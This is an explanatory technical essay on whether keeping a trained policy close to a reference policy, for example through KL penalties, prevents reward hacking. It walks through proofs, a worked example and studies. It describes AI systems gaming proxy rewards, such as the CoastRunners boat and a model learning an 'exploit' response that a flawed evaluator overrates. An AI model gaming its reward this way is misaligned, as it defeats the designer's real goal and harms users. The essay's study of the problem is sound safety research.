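# Does keeping a policy close to a reference limit reward hacking?

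## Proxy rewards and what it means to stay near a reference policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. A computer must be able to calculate the score, or reward, many thousands of times. It usually can't do this for the designer's actual goal, such as helping the person who asked a question, so the designer trains on a measurable substitute. The substitute is called the proxy reward, and the quantity it stands in for is the true reward. Reward hacking is optimization that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

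OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

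One common safeguard is to keep the trained system's behavior close to that of a system the designer already trusts. A boat that had to steer roughly as people do could not have spent the race in the lagoon. Developers of language models apply the same idea when they train a chatbot on a learned measure of human approval. They subtract more points the further its responses drift from those of the model they started with. How well this works depends on how "close" and "failure" are defined, and researchers have used several definitions of each.

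### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) treats a language model as a policy that takes a prompt and produces a response, which a reward function then scores. The designer keeps the new policy close to a reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example responses before reinforcement learning.

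Many tasks take more than one action. A policy's return is the reward it can expect over a whole run, with later steps counting for less:

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, R the reward function, sₜ and aₜ the state and action at step t, and γ a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The factor (1 − γ) puts return on the scale of a single step's reward, so a policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1.

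Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a policy's occupancy measure as the discounted share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The shares add up to 1. Return is a sum over time steps, and sorting the same terms by state and action gives

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

so expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, build on the geometry behind this. In a finite environment the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, whose corners belong to policies that never randomize. The proxy and the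 true reward are two directions through the same solid, and training on the proxy means climbing along one of them.

Return is not always linear in the action probabilities. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent in a hallway. If the agent tosses one coin to decide whether to always walk left or always walk right, it is blending those two policies. Tossing a new coin at every step gives the same average action probabilities but quite different walks. This difference disappears when the agent gives a single response to a prompt, because the occupancy measure is just the list of response probabilities.

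### An example with three responses

Suppose a language model can answer one prompt in three ways. A plain response does nothing for the user, a good response does what the user needs, and an exploit does harm but gets an excellent score from the evaluator that supplies the proxy reward.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
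| Exploit | 0.01 | −1 | 2 |

The reference policy scores 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48 in true reward and 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51 in proxy reward. The proxy is good by ordinary standards. It equals the true reward on 99 percent of the reference's responses, and its correlation with the true reward across all of them is about 0.83. A designer who read 50 sampled responses would have a 60 percent chance of seeing no exploit.

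*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similarly structured setup with one good output and a set of bad ones that the starting model rarely produces and the proxy overrates. The proxy's average error on the starting model's samples falls in proportion to the probability of a bad output. Even when that error is small, strong enough optimization against the proxy makes the trained model produce mostly bad outputs.

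### Measuring distance from the reference

The trained policy assigns response y probability π(y), and the reference policy assigns it probability π₀(y). Four measures of the distance between the two policies matter most here.

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved: TV = ½ Σ |π(y) − π₀(y)|. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses this convention. *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (Nishiyama and Sason, 2020) leaves out the ½, so its values are twice as large.

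The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy π₀ is the average log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to an output y, taken over outputs sampled from π: KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ). With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Chi-squared divergence is the squared ratio of policy probability to reference probability, averaged under the reference, minus one: χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y) / π₀(y) )² − 1. It penalizes large ratios far more than KL does.

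Under a likelihood-ratio cap, no response y can be more than M times as probable under the policy π as under the reference policy π₀: π(y) / π₀(y) ≤ M for every y.

The example shows how differently these measures behave. Moving 0.01 of probability from the plain response to the good one gives a total variation of 0.01, a KL of about 0.0002, a chi-squared of about 0.0004, and a largest ratio of 1.02. If the same 0.01 goes to the exploit instead, total variation is still 0.01, but KL is about 0.004, chi-squared is about 0.010, and the largest ratio is 2 because the exploit's probability has doubled.

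Some of these measures also bound others. Nishiyama and Sason give the inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), and a cap of M on the probability ratio forces χ² to be at most M − 1, so a cap limits both divergences. No comparable bounds hold in the other direction. For example, if a response has a reference probability of one in a billion, a policy can make it a thousand times more likely with a KL of less than 0.00001 nats.

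In tasks with many steps, a designer can apply any of these measures to the action probabilities in each state or to the occupancy measures, and the results can differ greatly. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the two choices coincide for single responses.

### Penalties, limits, short steps and early stopping

A reference policy's neighborhood is the set of policies within a stated distance of it. Designers have several ways to keep a trained policy in or near such a neighborhood.

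A KL penalty lowers the proxy reward by β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger β penalizes movement away from the reference more heavily (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trainers often estimate the divergence token by token and usually add the proxy score once, at the end of the response.

A hard limit sets a maximum distance and allows any policy inside it at no charge.

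Trust-region methods limit how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a version in which the training objective gives no further credit for making a favored token more likely once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction. Many small updates can still move the policy far from the starting model. The paper also sets the KL penalty to zero, on the grounds that keeping the policy near the starting model hinders the search for new ways of reasoning, so only the limit on each update remains.

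Early stopping halts training before the proxy reaches its maximum, which leaves the policy nearer to where it began.

The KL penalty has the advantage that its ideal outcome has an exact formula. The objective is the expected proxy reward minus β · KL(π‖π₀), and the policy that maximizes it is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( proxy(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this formula. To see why it holds, take logarithms and solve for the reward: proxy(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns the whole expression into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only between identical distributions. The maximum therefore lies at π = π\* and nowhere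 else. (Notation varies: Dandapanthula and colleagues write β for the inverse of this coefficient, so that a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They consider this a defect even when the reward is perfect, because a language model that can produce only one text lacks variety. On this view, the penalty preserves variety as well as guarding against a bad proxy.

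In the three-response example the highest-scoring response is the exploit. Lowering β makes the penalty weaker, with these results:

| Policy | Plain | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.262 | 0.699 | 0.039 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.66 | 0.170 | 0.759 | 0.071 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
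| β = 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.776 | 0.117 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 1.51 | −0.05 | 2.01 |

At first, most of the gain comes from replacing plain responses with good ones. But the exploit's probability always grows faster in relative terms, because its exponent is twice as large, and it overtakes that of the good response at a β of about 0.26. Real training only approximates these optima, since nobody can enumerate every response a language model might give.

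### Three questions that get confused

Whether a neighborhood prevents "hacking" has a different answer depending on which of three things the word means.

A proxy may be called hackable near the reference if the neighborhood contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues define two reward functions as hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). In the example, moving 0.01 of the reference policy's probability from plain to exploit raises the proxy from 0.51 to 0.53 and lowers the true reward from 0.48 to 0.47. A shift a thousand times smaller still moves the two rewards in opposite directions, so no KL limit above zero removes the disagreement. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any set of policies that contains an open set. They also write that hackability is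 "far from a guarantee of hacking," because the definition doesn't specify which policy training will reach. Every row of the table lies in a neighborhood with a hackable pair, including the rows where the user is better off.

A second meaning is that the true reward falls during training while the proxy keeps rising. In the table, this happens once β drops below about 0.66. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often it occurs in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated transition tables. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward function, then increased the optimization pressure in steps. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. That percentage depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, and it doesn't predict the rate for language models, but it shows that a flawed proxy often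 does no damage of this kind. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) plots the corresponding curve of gold reward, the score of a stronger evaluator that stands in for the true reward, against KL divergence from the starting policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's own behavior, and the policy optimized for that proxy must have a lower true reward than the reference. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulation learn to raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps. The highway flows freely, but everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely, and total commuting time is far worse than with ordinary human-like driving. They set the threshold at the reference's true reward because a designer whose optimized policy does worse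 than the reference might as well have used the reference.

In the example, the policy crosses that line at a β of about 0.36. At β = 0.5 it is already past the peak, so further gains in proxy reward lower true reward, but its true reward is still well above the reference's. A policy that ends with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference must have lost true reward at some point, and any stretch of training in which proxy reward rises and true reward falls contains a hackable pair. The reverse implications do not hold. True reward can fall during training and still end above the reference's, as it does at β = 0.5, and a hackable pair can exist without either happening.

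Even the strictest of these tests does not measure harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that the designer can pick any policy as the reference, so a policy that falls short of a very good reference may still be useful. They add that a single threshold cannot separate a policy that does slightly worse from one that does enormously worse. They would instead draw the line at what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system, and judge the size of a loss separately, since a robot that knocks over a vase has done damage without causing a catastrophe.

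## Why every open set of policies contains harmful trade-offs

In the three-response example, every KL limit above zero allows a policy that beats the reference on the proxy but does worse on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that the example is typical. In a finite environment, a proxy avoids such trade-offs across a whole region of policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates them all the same.

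### The theorem

The theorem covers decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state. It assumes nothing else about how actions lead from one state to another. The policies are stationary, which means their action probabilities depend only on the current state. A set of such policies is open if, for every policy in it, any small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. A policy that never takes some action cannot belong to an open set, because the probability of that action is already zero and cannot be lowered.

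A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same return under it. Two reward functions are equivalent on a set if they rank its policies in the same order, with the same ties. They are unhackable on the set if it contains no inversion, meaning a pair of policies that they rank in opposite order. By Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are also equivalent on it. So two non-trivial reward functions that are not equivalent on such a set must have an inversion somewhere in it.

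A proxy that is equivalent to the true reward can differ from it in only a few ways. When the agent gives a single response, the proxy must equal the true reward times a positive constant, plus an amount that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. In longer tasks, the designer may also add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the starting state's −Φ(s), so they shift every policy's return by the same amount.

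Functions in general are not subject to such a strict result. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the paper, Skalse compares max(0, x) with the S-shaped function tanh(x). The first is flat for negative x, so it loses distinctions that tanh(x) preserves, but wherever it rises, tanh(x) rises too. A proxy cannot harmlessly simplify the true reward in this way over an open set of policies, because return is linear in the occupancy measure.

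### The proof

Take any open set of policies. Each policy in it takes every action with positive probability, so it visits every state, and its occupancy measure μ is positive everywhere. That makes it possible to recover the policy from the occupancy measure:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ μ(s, a′), summing over all actions a′

Different policies in the set therefore have different occupancy measures, and a small change in either a policy or its occupancy measure means a small change in the other.

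The two descriptions also have the same number of dimensions. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. An occupancy measure has |S||A| entries, but they must satisfy one conservation equation per state, which again leaves |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. Each equation requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. By invariance of domain, a theorem in topology, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. So from any occupancy measure of an open set of policies, a small enough step in any direction that preserves the conservation equations leads to another occupancy measure of that set.

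Now compare the rewards. Changing the occupancy measure by a small vector v changes the return by the sum of v(s, a) · R(s, a). Write t and p for the parts of the true and proxy reward vectors that lie along the permitted directions. (The remaining part of each vector adds the same constant to every policy's return.) Neither t nor p is zero, because both rewards are non-trivial. If p is a positive multiple of t, the rewards are equivalent. If not, the vectors meet at some angle θ above zero, and this step separates them:

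v = p/|p| − t/|t|

Moving by v raises the proxy return by |p|(1 − cos θ) and lowers the true return by |t|(1 − cos θ). An open set contains a step along v if the step is small enough, and the policies at its two ends form an inversion. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the flat surfaces on which each return is constant. If the two surfaces through a policy differ, some policy between them has a higher return under the first reward and a lower return under the second.

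The step can start from any policy in the open set. Therefore, if a reference policy gives every action nonzero probability, some policies arbitrarily close to it have a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

In the three-response example, the occupancy measure is the list of response probabilities. Subtracting each reward's average across the three responses gives (0, 1, −1) for the true reward and (−1, 0, 1) for the proxy, with the responses ordered plain, good, exploit. These vectors are 120 degrees apart, although the two rewards have a correlation of 0.83 on the reference's responses. The correlation weights each response by its reference probability, so the exploit barely affects it, whereas the angle weights all three equally.

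The formula for v moves equal amounts of probability from the plain and good responses to the exploit, but a simpler step also works. Moving 0.001 of probability from plain to exploit raises the proxy reward from 0.510 to 0.512 and lowers the true reward from 0.480 to 0.479. The resulting KL divergence is about 0.00005 nats. Both rewards change in proportion to the size of the step, while KL divergence grows roughly with its square, so a step one-tenth the size produces about one-hundredth of the KL divergence.

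The 2022 paper gives a shorter argument for policies that can remember the past. An agent with this memory can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one throughout. If two rewards never conflict, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Blends of these two policies form a scale from 0 (always the worst) to 1 (always the best), and under each reward, every other policy has the same value as some point on the scale. Suppose a policy's position is 0.6 under the proxy and 0.4 under the true reward. The half-and-half blend then has a lower proxy reward than that policy and a higher true reward, which is an inversion. The two positions must therefore always match, so the rewards are equivalent. This argument needs the best and worst policies to be available, so it does not cover small neighborhoods.

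### Why a KL limit leaves room for an open set

Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, give an inequality that connects KL to ordinary distance. If q is the smallest probability that the reference π₀ gives to any response, then

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ‖π − π₀‖² / q

where ‖π − π₀‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. Every policy within a distance of √(qk) therefore has a KL of at most k nats, and the policies strictly inside that distance that give every response some probability form an open set. In the example q is 0.01, so a KL limit of 0.0001 nats admits everything within 0.001 of the reference.

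With many states, the same bound applies in each state separately. Limiting total variation or chi-squared divergence also permits harmful trade-offs, because both start at zero and grow continuously as the policy moves away from the reference. A likelihood-ratio cap permits them whenever it is above 1. In the example, the step of 0.001 makes the exploit 1.1 times as likely, so a cap of 1.1 permits it, and a tighter cap still above 1 permits a smaller step.

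The inequality needs a reference that gives every response some probability. If the reference gives an action zero probability, any policy that takes the action in a state it visits has infinite KL. A KL limit then forces that probability to be zero, so the neighborhood contains no open set. The theorem still applies after we delete the forbidden actions and any states that only they lead to, because the neighborhood contains an open set of the remaining policies. Whether it contains an inversion depends on how the two rewards score the remaining actions. If the reference in the example never produced the exploit, only the plain and good responses would be left, and the proxy scores both correctly. A second flawed response that the reference does produce could create inversions again. Total variation limits allow a little probability on actions the reference never takes, so their neighborhoods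 contain open sets even without deleting those actions.

It is hard to confirm by sampling that an output has exactly zero probability. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which examines language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check, points out that many correct answers are so improbable under the starting model that they never appear in samples. Training can make them likely enough to appear without changing which answers have nonzero probability. The same is true of exploits. A designer who finds none in 1,000 samples can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the probability of an exploit is below about 0.3 percent.

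### Restricting training to plausible policies

Corollary 2 of the 2022 paper covers two ways to exclude policies that a competent optimizer would never produce, and neither avoids harmful trade-offs. One keeps only near-optimal policies, whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best possible. The other keeps only near-deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, for a δ below 1. Both sets contain open sets, because mixing a little random action into an optimal or deterministic policy produces a policy that is still in the set, along with every policy close enough to it.

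In the example, the highest possible proxy reward is 2, which a policy earns by always producing the exploit. Two policies can both be close to that maximum and still differ in true reward. One produces the exploit 97 percent of the time and the plain response otherwise, for a proxy reward of 1.94 and a true reward of −0.97. The other produces the exploit 92 percent of the time and the good response otherwise, for a proxy reward of 1.92 and a true reward of −0.84. The first policy therefore has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the second.

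### Sets of policies that escape

A finite set of policies can be free of harmful trade-offs. Suppose the evaluator in the example simply ignored harm, so that it gave the exploit 0 instead of 2. Among the three policies that each always give one response, the true reward ranks good first, plain second and exploit last. The proxy also ranks good first but ties the other two, so it never reverses the true order of any pair.

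Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper shows that proxies of this kind always exist for finite sets of policies. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first point at which a ranking changes, when two policies that were ranked differently become tied. The reward function at that point is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it, provided it still distinguishes some policies.

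The original proviso requires only two policies with different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the occupancy measures must also not all lie on one line. If they do, return changes at a constant rate along the line, so a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equally. The simplest case is a set of two policies, where any tie makes the reward trivial. The 2026 paper calls the omission a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions intact.

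Even when the set of policies is finite, a reasonable-looking simplification of the true reward can be hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth two points.

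The finite case is of little help with training, which adjusts probabilities gradually. Once the agent can randomize, the blind evaluator fails too. Switching from always giving the plain response to giving the good response 10 percent of the time and the exploit 90 percent raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.1 but lowers the true reward from 0 to −0.8. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that Theorem 2 holds essentially because one can change a reward slightly without changing how it ranks finitely many policies. To do that on purpose, a designer would already need to know the true reward almost exactly.

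Some infinite sets of policies also have no harmful trade-offs, if they contain no open set. Take the policy that always gives the good response, together with every mixture of plain and exploit. The blind evaluator scores all the mixtures 0 and the good policy 1, so it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Adding the mixtures of good and exploit creates such a reversal, because 25 percent good and 75 percent exploit gets a proxy reward of 0.25 and a true reward of −0.5, while the plain response gets 0 on both. Skalse and colleagues give a pair of examples with this contrast and leave open which infinite sets are safe in general.

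The policies a neural network can represent may not form an open set. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different contexts of three tokens, each with its own next-token probabilities. A network with a trillion weights cannot vary all of these independently, so some small changes to any policy it represents would produce one it cannot represent. The 2022 theorem doesn't establish whether such a restricted set of policies contains harmful trade-offs.

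### A second proof, from gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mainly studies an agent that plans in a learned simulation, or world model, whose transition probabilities are slightly wrong. The paper calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because a policy has one occupancy measure in the simulation and another in reality, so there is no single space in which both returns are linear. The paper therefore uses a different method, which also helps with neural networks.

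The new proof works with action probabilities directly. For a given policy, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states and r the list of expected rewards in each state. The expected returns from each state are (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. Each of these returns is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Such functions are smooth, and if two of them are equal throughout a small open region, they are equal everywhere.

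At each policy, the gradient of a return points in the direction in which that return rises fastest. If two nonzero gradients point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. An open set of policies can therefore avoid inversions only if the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero.

Most of the proof shows that this makes the two returns rank all policies the same way. By rigidity, the gradients stay aligned across all policies that give every action some probability. Moving along a surface where one return is constant therefore keeps the other constant too. Each of these surfaces is in one piece, so policies with equal values of the first return have equal values of the second, and a higher value of the first always means a higher value of the second. The two returns are therefore equivalent on these policies, and by continuity they are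 also equivalent on policies that never take some actions.

The argument does not depend on why two returns differ, so it applies to both wrong rewards and wrong simulations, and the 2022 theorem is a special case. The exception for finite policy sets does not hold in general for simulations. The 2026 paper constructs a task and three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so no non-equivalent pair of models exists.

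The first part of the argument also applies to the weights of a neural network. If the gradients of the proxy and true returns with respect to the weights are both nonzero at the reference and point in different directions, some small change to the weights produces an inversion. With billions of weights, the two gradients are very unlikely to point in exactly the same direction. This does not prove that every network has inversions near the reference, but exceptions should be rare when the proxy is imperfect.

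### How much the theorem says about training

The theorem proves that a bad step exists, but not how large the loss would be or whether an optimizer would take that step.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their own definition "strict, arguably too strict." Their main concern is its symmetry. It counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence of hackability, although training on the proxy would rarely find such policies if they are complicated. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying because training may pass through them early, which gives people reason to trust the proxy before further optimization lowers the true reward.

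But they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized," which is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem does imply that any learned reward that is not a perfect match is hackable. Showing that it cannot be safely optimized also requires some account of which policies training reaches. Their recommendation to validate a trained policy before deploying it is sensible either way.

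Laidlaw and colleagues call the 2022 standard for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive." Their alternative compares the optimized policy only with the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict and uses it to prove that, under the paper's assumptions, the proxy it studies is not hackable. Such a proxy can still have inversions near the reference, so the same proxy may be unhackable under one paper's definition and hackable under another's.

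Another fix still compares policies but ignores small losses. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting an inversion only if the two policies' true rewards differ by more than a tolerance ε. For world models, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* requires the gap to exceed ε under both measures. Applied to rewards, that requirement would miss a pair of policies where the proxy rises slightly and the true reward collapses, so applying the tolerance only to the true reward is safer for a designer.

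Tolerance makes positive results possible. For rewards between 0 and 1, the 2026 paper proves that two transition models have no inversion above ε, on any set of policies, if

1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ)

Here δ is the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action, and ε refers to total return rather than the per-step average. The left side is the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. With a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee requires δ to be below 0.001 for a horizon of 10 steps and below 0.00001 for a horizon of 100 steps.

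In a finite environment, the true return changes continuously with the policy. So for any tolerance ε above zero, the reference policy has a neighborhood in which every policy's true return is within ε/2 of the reference's. Any two policies in that neighborhood differ in true return by at most ε, so no inversion there exceeds the tolerance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which says that any given neighborhood contains an inversion, though it may be tiny. Here the designer fixes the tolerance first and then chooses a neighborhood small enough to meet it.

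The resulting neighborhood can be very small. In the example, true reward ranges from −1 to 1, so two policies that differ by 0.05 in total variation differ by at most 0.1 in true reward. Keeping every policy within 0.025 of the reference is therefore enough for a tolerance of 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, which Sason and Verdú take as their starting point, KL is at least twice the square of total variation, so a KL limit of 0.00125 nats keeps policies within that distance. The policy at β = 1 improves true reward considerably, but its KL from the reference is 0.13 nats, about a hundred times that limit.

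## Which way the optimizer moves inside the neighborhood

The neighborhood of a reference policy almost always contains policies that raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Training on the proxy selects only for high proxy reward, so the true reward may rise or fall. For a KL penalty, a short calculation shows which way the policy moves.

### The covariance identity

Let k = 1/β, so that k = 0 is the reference policy and a larger k means a weaker penalty. In this notation, the formula for the KL penalty's ideal policy reads

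π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( k · proxy(y) ) / Z

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to k. The reference term is constant, the exponent contributes proxy(y), and the derivative of log Z is the policy's average proxy reward. Each response's probability therefore changes at the rate

dπ(y)/dk = π(y) · ( proxy(y) − E[proxy] )

A response gains probability if it scores above the policy's current average and loses probability if it scores below. Multiplying by the true reward and summing over responses gives

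dE[true]/dk = E[ true · (proxy − E[proxy]) ] = Cov(proxy, true)

with the covariance taken under the current policy, not the reference. The same calculation for the proxy gives its variance, so the proxy reward never falls as the penalty weakens. The true reward can go either way. The first small step away from the reference raises it exactly when the covariance is positive under the reference.

A hard KL limit leads to the same policies as a KL penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that varying the penalty weight β recovers the highest proxy reward available at each KL limit.

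With many prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt, so a designer who checks a proxy against human judgments over a whole dataset can be misled. A proxy that scores answers to easy questions high and answers to hard questions low can correlate well with the truth across the dataset but be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

The covariance is also a sum over pairs of different responses, with each pair counted once:

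Cov(proxy, true) = Σ π(y) π(y′) · ( proxy(y) − proxy(y′) ) · ( true(y) − true(y′) )

A pair adds to the sum if the two rewards rank its responses in the same order and subtracts if they rank them in opposite orders. So if the proxy ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, the true reward never falls along this path, even when the proxy gets the sizes of the differences wrong. The 2022 theorem still applies to such a proxy. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Always giving the middle response earns 1 on both measures, while giving the best one 45 percent of the time and the worst one otherwise earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 4.5. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, but weakening the KL penalty never lowers the true reward.

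### The path through the three-response example

In the running example, the two rewards disagree only about how the exploit compares with the other responses. The table shows what each pair of responses contributes to the covariance as the penalty weakens.

| β | Plain and good | Plain and exploit | Good and exploit | Covariance | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.245 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.225 | 0.480 | 0 |
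| 1 | 0.183 | −0.020 | −0.054 | 0.109 | 0.660 | 0.13 |
| 0.663 | 0.130 | −0.024 | −0.106 | 0 | 0.689 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | −0.025 | −0.182 | −0.123 | 0.659 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | −0.009 | −0.490 | −0.495 | −0.054 | 2.01 |

At the reference, the covariance between the proxy and true rewards is 0.225, so a weak push should raise the true reward by about 0.225/β. At β = 10, this predicts a true reward of 0.5025, and the exact value is 0.5023. As β falls, plain responses run out and the exploit becomes more common. At β ≈ 0.663, the mismatch between the proxy and true rewards on the exploit cancels the remaining benefit, so the true reward peaks there.

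The proxy's correlation of 0.83 with the true reward on the reference's responses therefore guarantees only that optimizing the proxy raises the true reward at first. Later progress depends on the covariance between the two under policies that give different responses.

A designer could in principle predict the whole path before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the total change in any second reward, at any β, equals its covariance under the reference with the weight exp(proxy/β)/Z. To apply this to the true reward, the designer needs only samples from the reference and someone to judge their true quality. But the estimate can depend on a few rare samples. At β = 0.25 the exploit's weight is about 52, but a sample of 50 responses will probably contain no exploit. If it contains none and is split about evenly between plain and good responses, the designer would predict a true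 reward of about 0.98 instead of −0.05.

### Covariance in trained language models

Real training follows gradients in a network's weights and need not stay on the ideal path. A more general version of the identity holds for any update. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average of any fixed property of the responses changes by

Cov( π_new(y) / π_old(y), property(y) )

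with the covariance taken under the old policy. This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. True reward is one such property. On the ideal path, the probability ratio rises with the proxy score, which gives back the identity above.

The researchers used GRPO, which compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt, to train a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. They rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and the share of correct suggestions varied between runs. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. When 75 or 90 percent of the training suggestions had been right, two of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50 percent, one of three runs did. With suggestions right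 25 percent of the time or less, or with none at all, the effect was near zero. The model could learn the task, since it reached 99 percent accuracy without suggestions. But agreeing with the suggestion was correlated with being right, so training also made agreement more common.

The covariance formula matched the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.016 in every condition. But it needs the probabilities from both before and after each update, so it can only explain a change after the fact. Soubki and colleagues say that it does not forecast a training run. In a second experiment, on grade-school word problems, they tracked 15 internal features of a model. Features that initially correlated positively with reward generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, but accuracy kept improving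 after that.

They distinguish this effect from reward hacking because it can occur even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants. The arithmetic reward was correct on every training question, and the unwanted habit caused problems on questions where the suggestions were no longer reliable.

### When a pass-or-fail check makes correct answers rarer

Many developers now train models on mathematics and code with a verifier, a program that gives a response 1 if it passes some check and 0 otherwise. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze the case where the verifier accepts some wrong answers, which they call hacks, but never rejects a correct one. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Correctness, the true reward here, is then p(1 − q).

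On the ideal KL-penalized path, such a verifier cannot reduce correctness. Weakening the penalty multiplies the odds of every accepted response by the same factor, so for any one prompt, q stays where the reference put it. Correct answers become more common as acceptance rises, and so do hacks. (If a hack is worse than a rejected answer, the picture changes. When hacks cost as much as correct answers earn and outnumber them under the reference, the true reward falls from the first step.)

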